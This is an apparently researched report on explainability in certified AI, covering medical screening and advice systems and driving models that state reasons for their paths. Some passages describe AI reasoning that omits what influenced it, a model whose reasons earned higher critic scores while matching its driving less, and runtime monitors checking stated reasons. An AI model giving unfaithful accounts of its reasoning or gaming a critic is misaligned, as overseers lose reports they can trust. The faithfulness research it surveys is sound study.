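The authorisation also created a new class of device and set conditions for every later product in that class. Makers must analyse hazards, describe their algorithms, and report clinical performance with confidence intervals. They must also train operators and define which software changes need a new review. The conditions don't require makers to use separate detectors for signs of disease or to explain individual results. Aeye Health obtained clearance for a competing system in the same class in 2022, according to Innolitics.

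The approval therefore depended on the outcome evidence. An opaque network with IDx-DR's results could have met the same conditions, but a system with the same detectors as IDx-DR and 60% sensitivity would have failed. The design may still have helped indirectly, by making the system more accurate or reassuring reviewers.

An explanation of each result would also have been of little use at the practice. Abràmoff and colleagues note that primary care doctors may not feel comfortable judging a retina, which means few of them could check a heat map. IDx-DR resembles a system at EASA's highest level of automation, where there is no user to receive an explanation.

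In its safety argument, the FDA reasoned that repeat screening gives further chances to find a missed case. An immediate repeat would find few of these cases, because the misses are not independent. If they were, two tests that each miss 12.6% of cases would together miss only 1.6%. But when operators photographed 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. A repeat a year later is more useful, because the disease may have progressed to a stage that IDx-DR detects reliably.

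### Approving an update

IDx locked its software before the trial, so the FDA authorised the same version that operators had tested. For a later version, the company, now named Digital Diagnostics, ran the new software on data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07% for the new version. Old recordings are more useful here than in driving, because a retina looks the same whatever the software's output. But developers who reuse one set of images may gradually fit their software to it.

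Old recordings are not enough to test a new camera, because the camera changes the pictures. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* reports that the company therefore recruited new participants at eight practices in 2023 to test a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye.

That camera covers less of the retina and gives less contrast, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, so the software gets less information.

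### What routine use has added

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Figures from studies of its use outside the original trial vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

Picture quality is a larger problem than the trial suggested. IDx-DR rejected the pictures of 4% of trial participants, but in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* it rejected the pictures of 15% of patients (209 of 1,350). *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% for severe disease, but these figures exclude patients with missing or unusable pictures, and including them lowered all the values. Rejecting poor pictures is a sensible safety measure, but each patient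 affected still needs an appointment elsewhere.

The reference standard also affects the result. In the study of 1,350 patients, two specialists agreed with IDx-DR on all 795 people it had cleared. But they judged the same pictures as the software, so they could not find disease that the pictures didn't show. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test with the same kind of reference, ten points higher than in the trial that used wider pictures as its reference. A Dutch study in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* found a sensitivity of 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another.

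High sensitivity can come with many false alarms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed a referral, but it flagged 332 patients in total, so more than half of the referrals would have been unnecessary. Its specificity works out at about 69%.

An imperfect test can find more disease than a perfect one if more people take it. Among 100 people with the disease, a test with 87% sensitivity finds 87 cases if everyone takes it, while a perfect test finds 50 if only half do. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

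*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* also reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, and calls this exceptional. The manufacturer's liability partly answers European pilots' argument about responsibility, because a doctor who cannot check the result has less need to understand it if the manufacturer is liable for its errors.

### OncoFlow and the British workshop

Most medical AI advises clinicians instead of replacing them, which may make explanations more useful. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed explanations with people from industry, the health service, universities and government at an online workshop on 18 March 2025. The workshop was part of AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies study regulatory problems using real products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises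 the participants' views. They ran no experiment, and the agency states that the document is not formal policy.

Their main example was OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from a patient's records and another matches them to treatments, using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The participants compared three ways to explain it:

- An explainability statement describes in writing how the system works in general. Participants wanted a standard template, because current statements often say too little about how people will use the information.
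- Model reasoning shows the steps from one patient's data to the recommendation. Participants considered it a useful starting point if it also showed which data were missing. A patient's wishes or home situation, for example, may not be in the records.
- Quantitative methods calculate how much each input contributed to an output. Participants doubted that such numbers would always match clinical reasoning.

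The best-known quantitative method, SHAP, divides the credit for a result among the inputs. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 10% without information on blood pressure or cholesterol, 30% with blood pressure alone, 20% with cholesterol alone, and 60% with both. Blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 30. Cholesterol adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The shares add up to the full rise of 50 points, but they don't show that the two inputs have a much larger effect together than separately. The calculation also depends on how the method fills in "missing" inputs, and workshop participants noted that such methods themselves need explaining.

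The participants thought that regulators, clinicians and patients need different information. Regulators need proof that a system is safe and effective, along with an account of its general behaviour. Clinicians need to judge whether a recommendation for a particular patient fits medical practice, preferably from a summary with more detail on request. Patients need a plain account of how a decision about them was made so that they can give informed consent, and they value clear information on treatment options and side effects.

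Much of this does not involve explaining the model. Proof of safety justifies the claim that a system is safe, and a doctor can describe side effects without knowing anything about the software.

The MHRA also reports from its earlier work that explanation methods often "do not truly open the black box" but add another layer that people have to interpret, which can increase the risk of human error. Many explanations are also too unclear or give too little detail to help. The workshop nevertheless recommended planning for explanations from the start of development and testing them with users.

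The MHRA cites a standard, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, that allows for opaque systems. If a manufacturer cannot fully explain a system, it should justify this and provide suitable mitigations. For a system like IDx-DR, these could include rejecting poor-quality images and referring those patients to a specialist. EASA takes a similar approach to gaps in explainability.

### The false-hope debate

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They called it a "false hope" that current explainability methods would help clinicians with decisions about individual patients. A heat map can mark part of an X-ray without showing what the model found there, and the viewer may assume the model found the right thing. They favoured rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and outside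 data, and warned against making explainability a requirement.

Explanations may do harm if they make a poor system look convincing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's finding that people trusted explainable AI more even when it was less accurate. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding".

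Safety researchers at York and a hospital doctor in Bradford see a more limited but useful role for explanations. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) uses them as evidence in part of a safety case. Its example is a network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may force doctors to put it back urgently, while waiting too long increases the risk of pneumonia.

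They first had to justify using an opaque model, so they compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Their convolutional network, a type of model often used for images, scored 0.923, while logistic regression, a simple formula that people can read, scored 0.827. The network therefore misordered about 8 in 100 such pairs, and the formula about 17.

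At least for this task, this result conflicts with the MHRA's statement that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. But an opaque model was not necessarily more accurate, since a simpler neural network scored only 0.784.

### Three explanations in a safety case

Jia and colleagues then used explanations to support three claims about the ventilator model.

They wanted to show that they had chosen suitable training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so their records might teach the network to remove it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. They then estimated how much each training example had influenced the error. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again, so the team excluded this group. The explanation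 led to a concrete decision, but a single test patient is weak evidence for it.

The network's inputs were ranked by average importance to show that it relied on medically sensible information. Sedation, the oxygen supply and the ventilator's settings ranked highest, consistent with an existing clinical checklist. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no effect. The ranking would have revealed heavy reliance on an irrelevant input. But an average can hide a problem in a small group of patients, and the ranking is useful only if it accurately reflects how the network uses its inputs.

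To test robustness, Jia and colleagues searched for the smallest input changes that would reverse a prediction. For a 78-year-old woman, at least five inputs had to change before the network classified her as ready. They acknowledge that one patient does not establish robustness, and they mark this part of the argument as unfinished.

They also accept Ghassemi's point that an explanation describes what a model does without showing that the model is right. In their view, clinicians have to judge whether the model is right, and explanations give them something to judge. They conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety on their own, and that a model like theirs would often still need clinical trials.

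The two positions are mostly compatible. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to using explanations to support decisions about individual patients, while Jia and colleagues mostly use them before deployment, when experts have time to investigate. Both groups require validation. IDx-DR's approval fits this division, because its developers used medical knowledge to build the detectors and the FDA relied on the trial.

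### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

If a clinician has the final say, an explanation should make it easier to reject wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms.

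| Form of advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list of five, the last two columns refer to the top diagnosis.

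Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, 7.2 points above a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost none.

The gain seems to come from the AI being right more often when it produced the reasoning steps (80% of cases, compared with 75% without them). Radiologists also followed correct advice more often when they saw the reasoning, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every form. A statistical adjustment across all cases still favoured the reasoning, so it may have some benefit of its own. Finding out whether the written steps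 reflect how the model reached its answer requires tests on the model.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* examined AI that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions misled some users. Their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 when they saw a wrong prediction with an explanation, and by 0.056 when they saw one without. Explanations should lower confidence more when the prediction is wrong, as they did here, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

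A clinician who checks an AI's advice acts as a runtime monitor, and in the radiology experiment participants in every group missed at least a quarter of the AI's errors. A hospital could measure how often its own clinicians miss errors by mixing cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, into training sessions. This would be a better test of safety than asking clinicians whether they find the explanations helpful. Participants in the experiment rated all three forms of advice as similarly helpful, although one of them led most radiologists to accept wrong diagnoses.

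## Driving models that state their reasons, and whether the reasons are true

Some recent driving models produce a written reason for each planned path. These reasons could replace some of the evidence that investigators lose when a single end-to-end network does the driving. The model might leave a sentence such as "slow down for the person pushing a bicycle" instead of object labels and predicted paths like those in Uber's logs. An investigator can rely on that sentence only if it names what actually made the car slow down.

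Wayve, a British self-driving company, built two early models that explain driving in words. LINGO-1, from 2023, commented on driving without controlling the car. Wayve trained it on recordings of expert drivers describing what they were doing as they drove. LINGO-2, from 2024, produced both the commentary and the car's path, and Wayve tested it on public roads. The company acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the explanations matched the model's decisions.

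### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures into both text and a driving path. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts pictures from two front cameras and the car's recent motion into a sequence of numbers.
2. A language model extends this sequence with a short reason, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.
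3. A separate network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it into a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

All this takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of them for the reason.

The action expert receives both the reason and what the language model has computed from the pictures and the car's motion, so it could produce a sensible path without using the reason. Only tests on the trained model can show whether it uses the reason.

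NVIDIA trained and tested its models on 80,000 hours of driving and added reasons to 700,000 video segments. The labellers, mostly AI models such as GPT-5, picked a moment about half a second before the driver changed speed or direction and looked for causes only in the two seconds before that moment. This limit prevents an error in older datasets, where a reason could refer to something that had not happened yet. The labellers then chose a decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to the causes. An AI grader, which agreed with people in 92% of cases, scored these reasons more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones.

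The labellers did not know why the driver had acted, so they inferred a likely reason from the video. The model learned to produce the explanation that such an observer would write, but its training does not require that explanation to identify what determined the model's own path.

### Rewarding reasons that match the path

After this training, some of the model's reasons contradicted its path. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first comes from an AI critic, which compares the reason with the label and gives it 0 to 5 points. The second comes from a rule-based check, which extracts the intended behaviour from the text, classifies the path (for example, "gentle deceleration, straight ahead"), and gives one point if speed and steering both match. The third favours paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to what the human driver did.

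NVIDIA compared the rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion adjustable numbers.

| Training | Score for the reason | Match between reason and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

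The second row shows a risk of judging a model by its explanations. Rewarding only good reasons raised their score by 45% but made them match the path less well.

The reward for matching fixed that problem, but neither it nor the critic's reward depends on what caused the model to act. If the car brakes for a red light and the text gives a pedestrian as the reason, speed and steering still match. The critic would penalize that reason only if the label gave a different cause, and the label is an observer's guess.

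### Better driving is separate evidence

Training on reasons seemed to improve the driving. In difficult cases, the error in the best of six predicted paths was 0.87 metres, about 12% lower than the 0.99 metres for a model trained only on paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% instead of 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scenario, and the average distance driven between close encounters for which the car was responsible barely changed.

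These gains don't show that the stated reason determines how the car drives. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs compute the reason and the car's path from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the reason. It adds that a faster model may keep the benefit of training on reasons without keeping the reasons faithful. Good driving also doesn't require a large language model. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a model with 68 million parameters outscores Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have 10 billion each, in NVIDIA's own simulator.

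In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters. It takes input from up to seven cameras and can also output its decision as a short label such as "yield". NVIDIA reports a simulator score of 1.50 for it and 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, with overlapping error ranges. On NVIDIA's benchmark for driving reasons, the new model scores 0.433 and its predecessor 0.414. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scores 0.502 even though it plays no part in producing Alpamayo's paths, so a high score on this benchmark cannot be evidence of faithfulness.

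Alpamayo 2 Edge, the smallest successor, runs on a car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model generates a reason only when needed, to save computing time. This is sensible, but it could leave a gap in the evidence. If the model fails to recognise a hazard, it may treat the situation as routine, and the log would contain no reason for the seconds an investigator most needs to understand.

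### What heat maps taught researchers

Researchers had already found the same problem with heat maps, also called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

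Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the test because they changed when the network's weights were scrambled. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps after scrambling. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, much as an ordinary edge detector does. They looked convincing because people expect an explanation to outline the object.

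Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant clue when the user doesn't know what the clue is. They added artificial clues, such as a small tag or a blurred background, to X-rays and dog photographs, and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. Heat maps, scores for human concepts, and lists of the most influential training pictures did not reliably reveal the reliance when the clue was unknown, and blur was especially hard to detect. Some heat maps also suggested that networks relied on a clue when they did not.

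This is a serious limitation for certification, because an assessor usually looks for faults that nobody has thought of. In the landing example, engineers had to suspect the white markings before they could confirm their suspicion by removing the markings from the pictures.

More recent work confirms that an explanation can look right without being faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines training methods that push a network's explanations towards the relevant part of a picture. The methods improved the explanations' plausibility more consistently than their faithfulness, and one made the network more robust but its explanations less faithful. The paper adds that even a faithful explanation may show that the network relies on the wrong evidence.

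### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning allows a simpler test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model changed its answer to the suggested one, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

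Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it compares the explanation with a cause that the researchers control. A driving model has no multiple-choice answer to change, so researchers measure how far its path moves instead.

### Replacing the reason while the car drives

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's autonomous vehicle laboratory, tested other developers' publicly available driving models in a simulator. It first measured how often a model's stated reason matched its action. For ORION, a research model, the two matched in at least 74% of cases in every situation tested. Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in some situations, for example matching in 47% of cases when close to a crossing pedestrian, partly because its text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl.

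They then replaced only the reason. On an empty road, they gave ORION text it had earlier produced before braking, and measured the change in the distance it planned to cover in the next three seconds.

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter distance | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The original reason | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

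The text affected the path, but its meaning did not matter. ORION's reasons matched its actions well because both followed from the same pictures.

Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. Its reasons influenced its driving, even though it was the model with the poorer match. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, although the road was empty, the simulated vehicle covered 20 metres less in six seconds. A reason for accelerating made it plan to go slightly farther. On another route, the vehicle got stuck in all four attempts because of obstacles it had made up, but it completed all four when the researchers supplied a reason to accelerate.

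The simulator probably exaggerates this influence. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and unfamiliar pictures may have made it depend more on the text.

### The same question on real roads

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving. They changed the decision in a reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might move it a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

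effect of meaning = shift after changed reason − shift after paraphrase

For comparison, blanking out the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. Changing the meaning of its stated reason moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 metres, or 14 to 19% as much. ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA, reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car went to the side its reason stated. AutoVLA did so in 66 of 74 real-road scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 in 71 of 155, no better than chance. This may overstate the problem, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that moves right around a parked truck on a left-hand bend can follow its reason exactly and still end up on the left. Even so, the result agrees with Nguyen and colleagues in that AutoVLA's words matched its path well but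 had little influence through their meaning.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) disagrees with both studies about Alpamayo 1.5. Its researchers call the model's reasoning "ornamental". When they inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, the model produced nearly identical paths as long as it had camera images or the car's recent motion.

The three studies use different scenes and insert text in different ways, which may explain some of their disagreement. Plausibly, clear pictures outweigh the text, and the text matters more when the pictures are unfamiliar or uninformative. An assessor therefore can't rely on a published benchmark for the answer, and needs tests of the developer's exact model within its operational design domain.

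NVIDIA's use of reinforcement learning may have given the stated reason more influence. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with it, unlike the public version of Alpamayo-R1, and both Nguyen and Manalu found that the reason generally had more influence on the newer model. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer model also had more training data and a stronger language model.

### A true action, a plausible reason and another cause

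In one of Manalu and colleagues' scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason for moving right. When the researchers erased the truck from the pictures, the model instead gave a vehicle entering from the right as its reason for moving left. The path stayed almost the same, so the truck cannot have determined it.

In a hypothetical case, a car approaches a cyclist behind a van. The van brakes, the car slows down, and the log reads "Slow down for the cyclist". This could mislead an assessor, because slowing down is correct and the reason is sensible, but the car's path depends on the van's brake lights rather than the cyclist. The developers can discover this by editing the camera images and checking whether the path changes.

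| Scene | Stated reason | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and braking van | Slow down for the cyclist | Slows down |
| Van removed | Slow down for the cyclist | Keeps its speed |
| Cyclist removed | Slow down for the van | Slows down |

Suppose the assessor has only 300 recorded scenes with a cyclist, and no edited pictures. The car slows down in all 270 scenes where a vehicle ahead is braking, and in six of the 30 where the road ahead is empty. It succeeds in 276 of the 300 scenes, or 92%, and each time it gives a reason that names the cyclist.

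The assessor could conclude that the car usually slows down for cyclists and occasionally fails to see one. The developer would then add more pictures of cyclists, which would not help, because the text shows that the model already recognises them. The assessor might also allow the car on quiet country roads because they have less traffic, but there it would fail to slow down for four cyclists out of five.

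Sorting the 300 results by whether a vehicle was ahead would have revealed the problem without any explanation. The stated reason did harm by making that analysis seem unnecessary.

Removing an object from a scene can also give a misleading result. If a car stops at a red light with a pedestrian in front of it, either is enough to make it stop, so erasing the pedestrian changes nothing. Tests of this kind need scenes with only one good reason to act, and Nguyen and colleagues designed theirs that way.

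### A changed reason as a warning

A stated reason can be useful without being fully faithful. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a runtime monitor that checks whether the path carries out the stated reason. In the invented case, the monitor could raise an alarm once the van is gone, because the text calls for slowing down but the path doesn't slow. It would find nothing wrong while the van is there. The check is harder than it sounds because a reason may refer to "the cyclist", while the path is a list of coordinates. The monitor therefore has to locate the cyclist, which again depends on perception.

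*Lost in Fog* (2026) examines a different warning sign, a change in the model's stated reason. The study disturbed the camera images of 1,996 clips in eight ways and compared Alpamayo R1's output before and after. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed and 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same.

For this model, a changed reason is therefore a good sign that something is wrong, but an unchanged one is weak reassurance, since a shift of 4 metres is more than a lane's width. The test also compares each disturbed picture with a clean copy, which a car in real fog does not have. A practical monitor would have to compare pictures from different cameras or successive moments instead.

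Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say* (2026) describes a reward that combines the accuracy of the path with a critic's score for faithfulness. The model may learn to satisfy the critic without becoming more faithful, as NVIDIA's small model did when its reasons scored better but matched its driving less. An assessor should therefore test such a model with changes not used in its training.

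### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can understand directly. Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

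Rudin's main example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. The argument is strongest for data like these, where each input has a meaning by itself, unlike a pixel in an image. On the ventilator data, a readable formula performed clearly worse than an opaque network.

Driving systems can still adopt part of the idea. NVIDIA suggests that a conventional planner could use Alpamayo 2 Super's decision label, such as "yield". If the planner received the label but none of the network's other internal data, the label would influence the path by design. The network might still choose "yield" for the wrong reason, but investigators would have a reliable record of the decision, like the stage outputs in Uber's logs. However, a short label omits details that the action expert can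 use.

### Traffic law as a program

Another approach checks the car's behaviour against rules written by people. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes a system that turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and continuously checks the vehicle against them. The system comes from Ignite, a software venture of the car supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung company. In an opinion piece, *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Horrocks argues for proving how cars "think". He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, so he has an interest in the approach.

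A rule might be that a car is speeding if its speed exceeds the limit on its stretch of road. Given the facts "speed 56 km/h" and "limit 50 km/h", the program concludes that the car is speeding and can list the rule and both facts. This explanation is faithful by construction, because the list contains exactly what the program used to reach its conclusion.

Larkin writes that the system can provide evidence of why a vehicle "made every decision". This is an overstatement if a neural network does the driving. The rules explain why an action is legal or illegal, which is closer to a safety justification than to a model explanation. That is enough for some disputes, such as Sweden's complaint about Tesla's speeding, which concerned only what the car did.

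The facts still have to come from perception. In Tempe, Uber's software would not have applied a rule about giving way to pedestrians, because it never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. Many laws also use vague terms such as "adequate distance", so somebody has to choose a number, as with the safe-distance formulas.

### SAFEXPLAIN: explaining why a network meets its requirements

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project, combines explanations with the architecture around the network. BSC, the Barcelona supercomputing centre and a project partner, describes deep learning software that engineers can trace from end to end, with methods for judging whether to trust an individual prediction. BSC also describes a set of safety patterns, which are standard designs for combining a network with other components. The more a network affects safety, the more demanding its pattern is.

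The project produced AI-FSM, a development process that adds steps for data and training to conventional functional safety management. It applied its methods to cars, trains and satellites, and planned reviews by certification experts inside and outside the group. Its central question is why the software meets its safety requirements, which a developer can answer without a faithful explanation of every output. The project's approach therefore fits existing certification better than using a model that states reasons for its driving.

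### Could explanations become a route to certification?

*Explainable AI* argues for moving from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". It compares explanations to structural inspections, which can reveal a weakness before anything breaks. It proposes checking explanations against known physics, studying how they change in unusual conditions, and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

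The first part suits the paper's own field, fluid mechanics, where any correct account of the airflow must obey known laws. In driving, physics determines how much distance a car needs to stop, but not which of two cars should go first. *Lost in Fog* supports the second part, with the limits already described. The third would fail for a model like ORION, whose text could be perfectly consistent even if its meaning had no effect on the path.

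The paper itself warns that explanations can be illusory and calls for tests of their faithfulness. Those tests are also performance tests, but of the explanation. To claim with 95% confidence that the stated cause matters in at least 99% of cases, a developer needs, by the zero-failure rule, about 300 suitable scenes in a row in which removing that cause changes the path. Manalu and colleagues prepared 157 edited objects for Alpamayo 1.5 and reviewed the results by hand. Even if all 157 had passed, they would have supported a claim of only about 98%. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

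## Explanations for the public and for ethics review

Engineers can check whether a car's stated reason is true by editing a camera image, but passengers can only compare the reason with what they see through the window. Most experiments on trust in automated vehicles therefore measure how people react to a message, regardless of how it was produced.

In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested such messages on 64 people in a driving simulator where the car sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("how" information), some heard the reason, such as an obstacle ahead ("why" information), some heard both and some heard nothing. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. A message could help these people, who were still driving, prepare for what came next, which a robotaxi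 passenger does not need to do.

### Wrong reasons for correct driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) gave 232 people in the United States wrong explanations for correct driving. Each participant watched videos of nine simulated situations, each in three versions that differed only in the car's spoken and written explanation.

| Explanation | Example, when the car brakes for a pedestrian | Would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) |
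|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Braking for a pedestrian | 37% | 5.2 |
| Right action, wrong reason | Braking for a cyclist | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | Merging right because of a cyclist | 16% | 2.8 |

When the car announced a wrong action that would have caused a crash, confidence fell by roughly another half a point.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that the explanation affected ratings of the driving, but the participants' reaction may be reasonable. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the person, as Uber's software did in Tempe, and may make a more serious mistake next time. This inference is sound if the car's explanation reflects what it used to decide. It is much weaker for a model like ORION, whose path did not depend on the meaning of its text, and a passenger can't tell which kind of car they are in.

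The experiment shows that errors reduce trust, but it doesn't show that correct explanations increase it, because every version included an explanation. Participants saw every situation three times with different wording, which probably made the errors more noticeable than on a real ride. Their average age was under 24, and the researchers recruited some from a student pool.

In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) criticise earlier research for relying on surveys and simulators and often over-representing technology enthusiasts. They studied 144 people in real traffic and found that breathing, camera and voice measurements were a practical way to infer how passengers felt. Researchers could use these measurements to test whether an explanation calms passengers on a real ride, but would need other evidence to judge whether the passengers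 have good reason to be calm.

Blind and low-vision passengers need explanations to learn what other passengers can see by looking outside, such as that the car is waiting for a cyclist. They are also less likely to notice when an explanation is wrong, so its accuracy matters more. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people describe trusting others with their lives as something they already do every day. To keep their confidence, a driverless car has to behave consistently and explain its actions in time.

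### When trust is warranted

Trust is warranted if the system really is as safe as the person believes. An explanation helps with this if it makes people more willing to use a safe car, less willing to use an unsafe one, or both. To find out, researchers have to test both kinds of car, with and without explanations. Suppose they get these results:

| | Would ride in the safe car | Would ride in the unsafe car | Difference |
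|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Explanation | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The explanation increased trust in both cars and halved the difference in trust between them. Researchers who tested only the safe car would have reported a success.

*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a study in which 206 licensed drivers were randomly assigned an interface with either more or less information and reported their trust, confidence and comfort. A similar experiment could measure warranted trust if the car's safety also differed between groups.

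The closest evidence is the experiment with radiologists, in which seeing the AI's reasoning did little to help them reject wrong advice. Kaufman and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which explanations increased it. They expect people to detect errors more easily in driving than in medicine, because most adults know what a pedestrian looks like. That knowledge should help passengers notice crude mistakes. It would not help with the hypothetical car that slows down for a van's brake lights and gives the cyclist as its reason, because both the action and the reason look right.

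### Reasons, safety records and approvals

A published safety record or an independent approval could also help people decide whether to trust a car. People can compare such evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the car is safe than if it is unsafe. Someone who starts out thinking the car is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then sees evidence with a ratio of 4, should consider it four times as likely to be safe as unsafe.

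Suppose that a safe car has one injury crash per million km and an unsafe one has four. Suppose also that a safe car's stated reasons fit what the passenger sees 99% of the time, and an unsafe car's do so 97% of the time. A record of *n* crashes over *d* million km is then (1/4)ⁿ × e^(3*d*) times as likely for a safe car as for an unsafe one.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A 10 km ride without a crash | 1.00003 |
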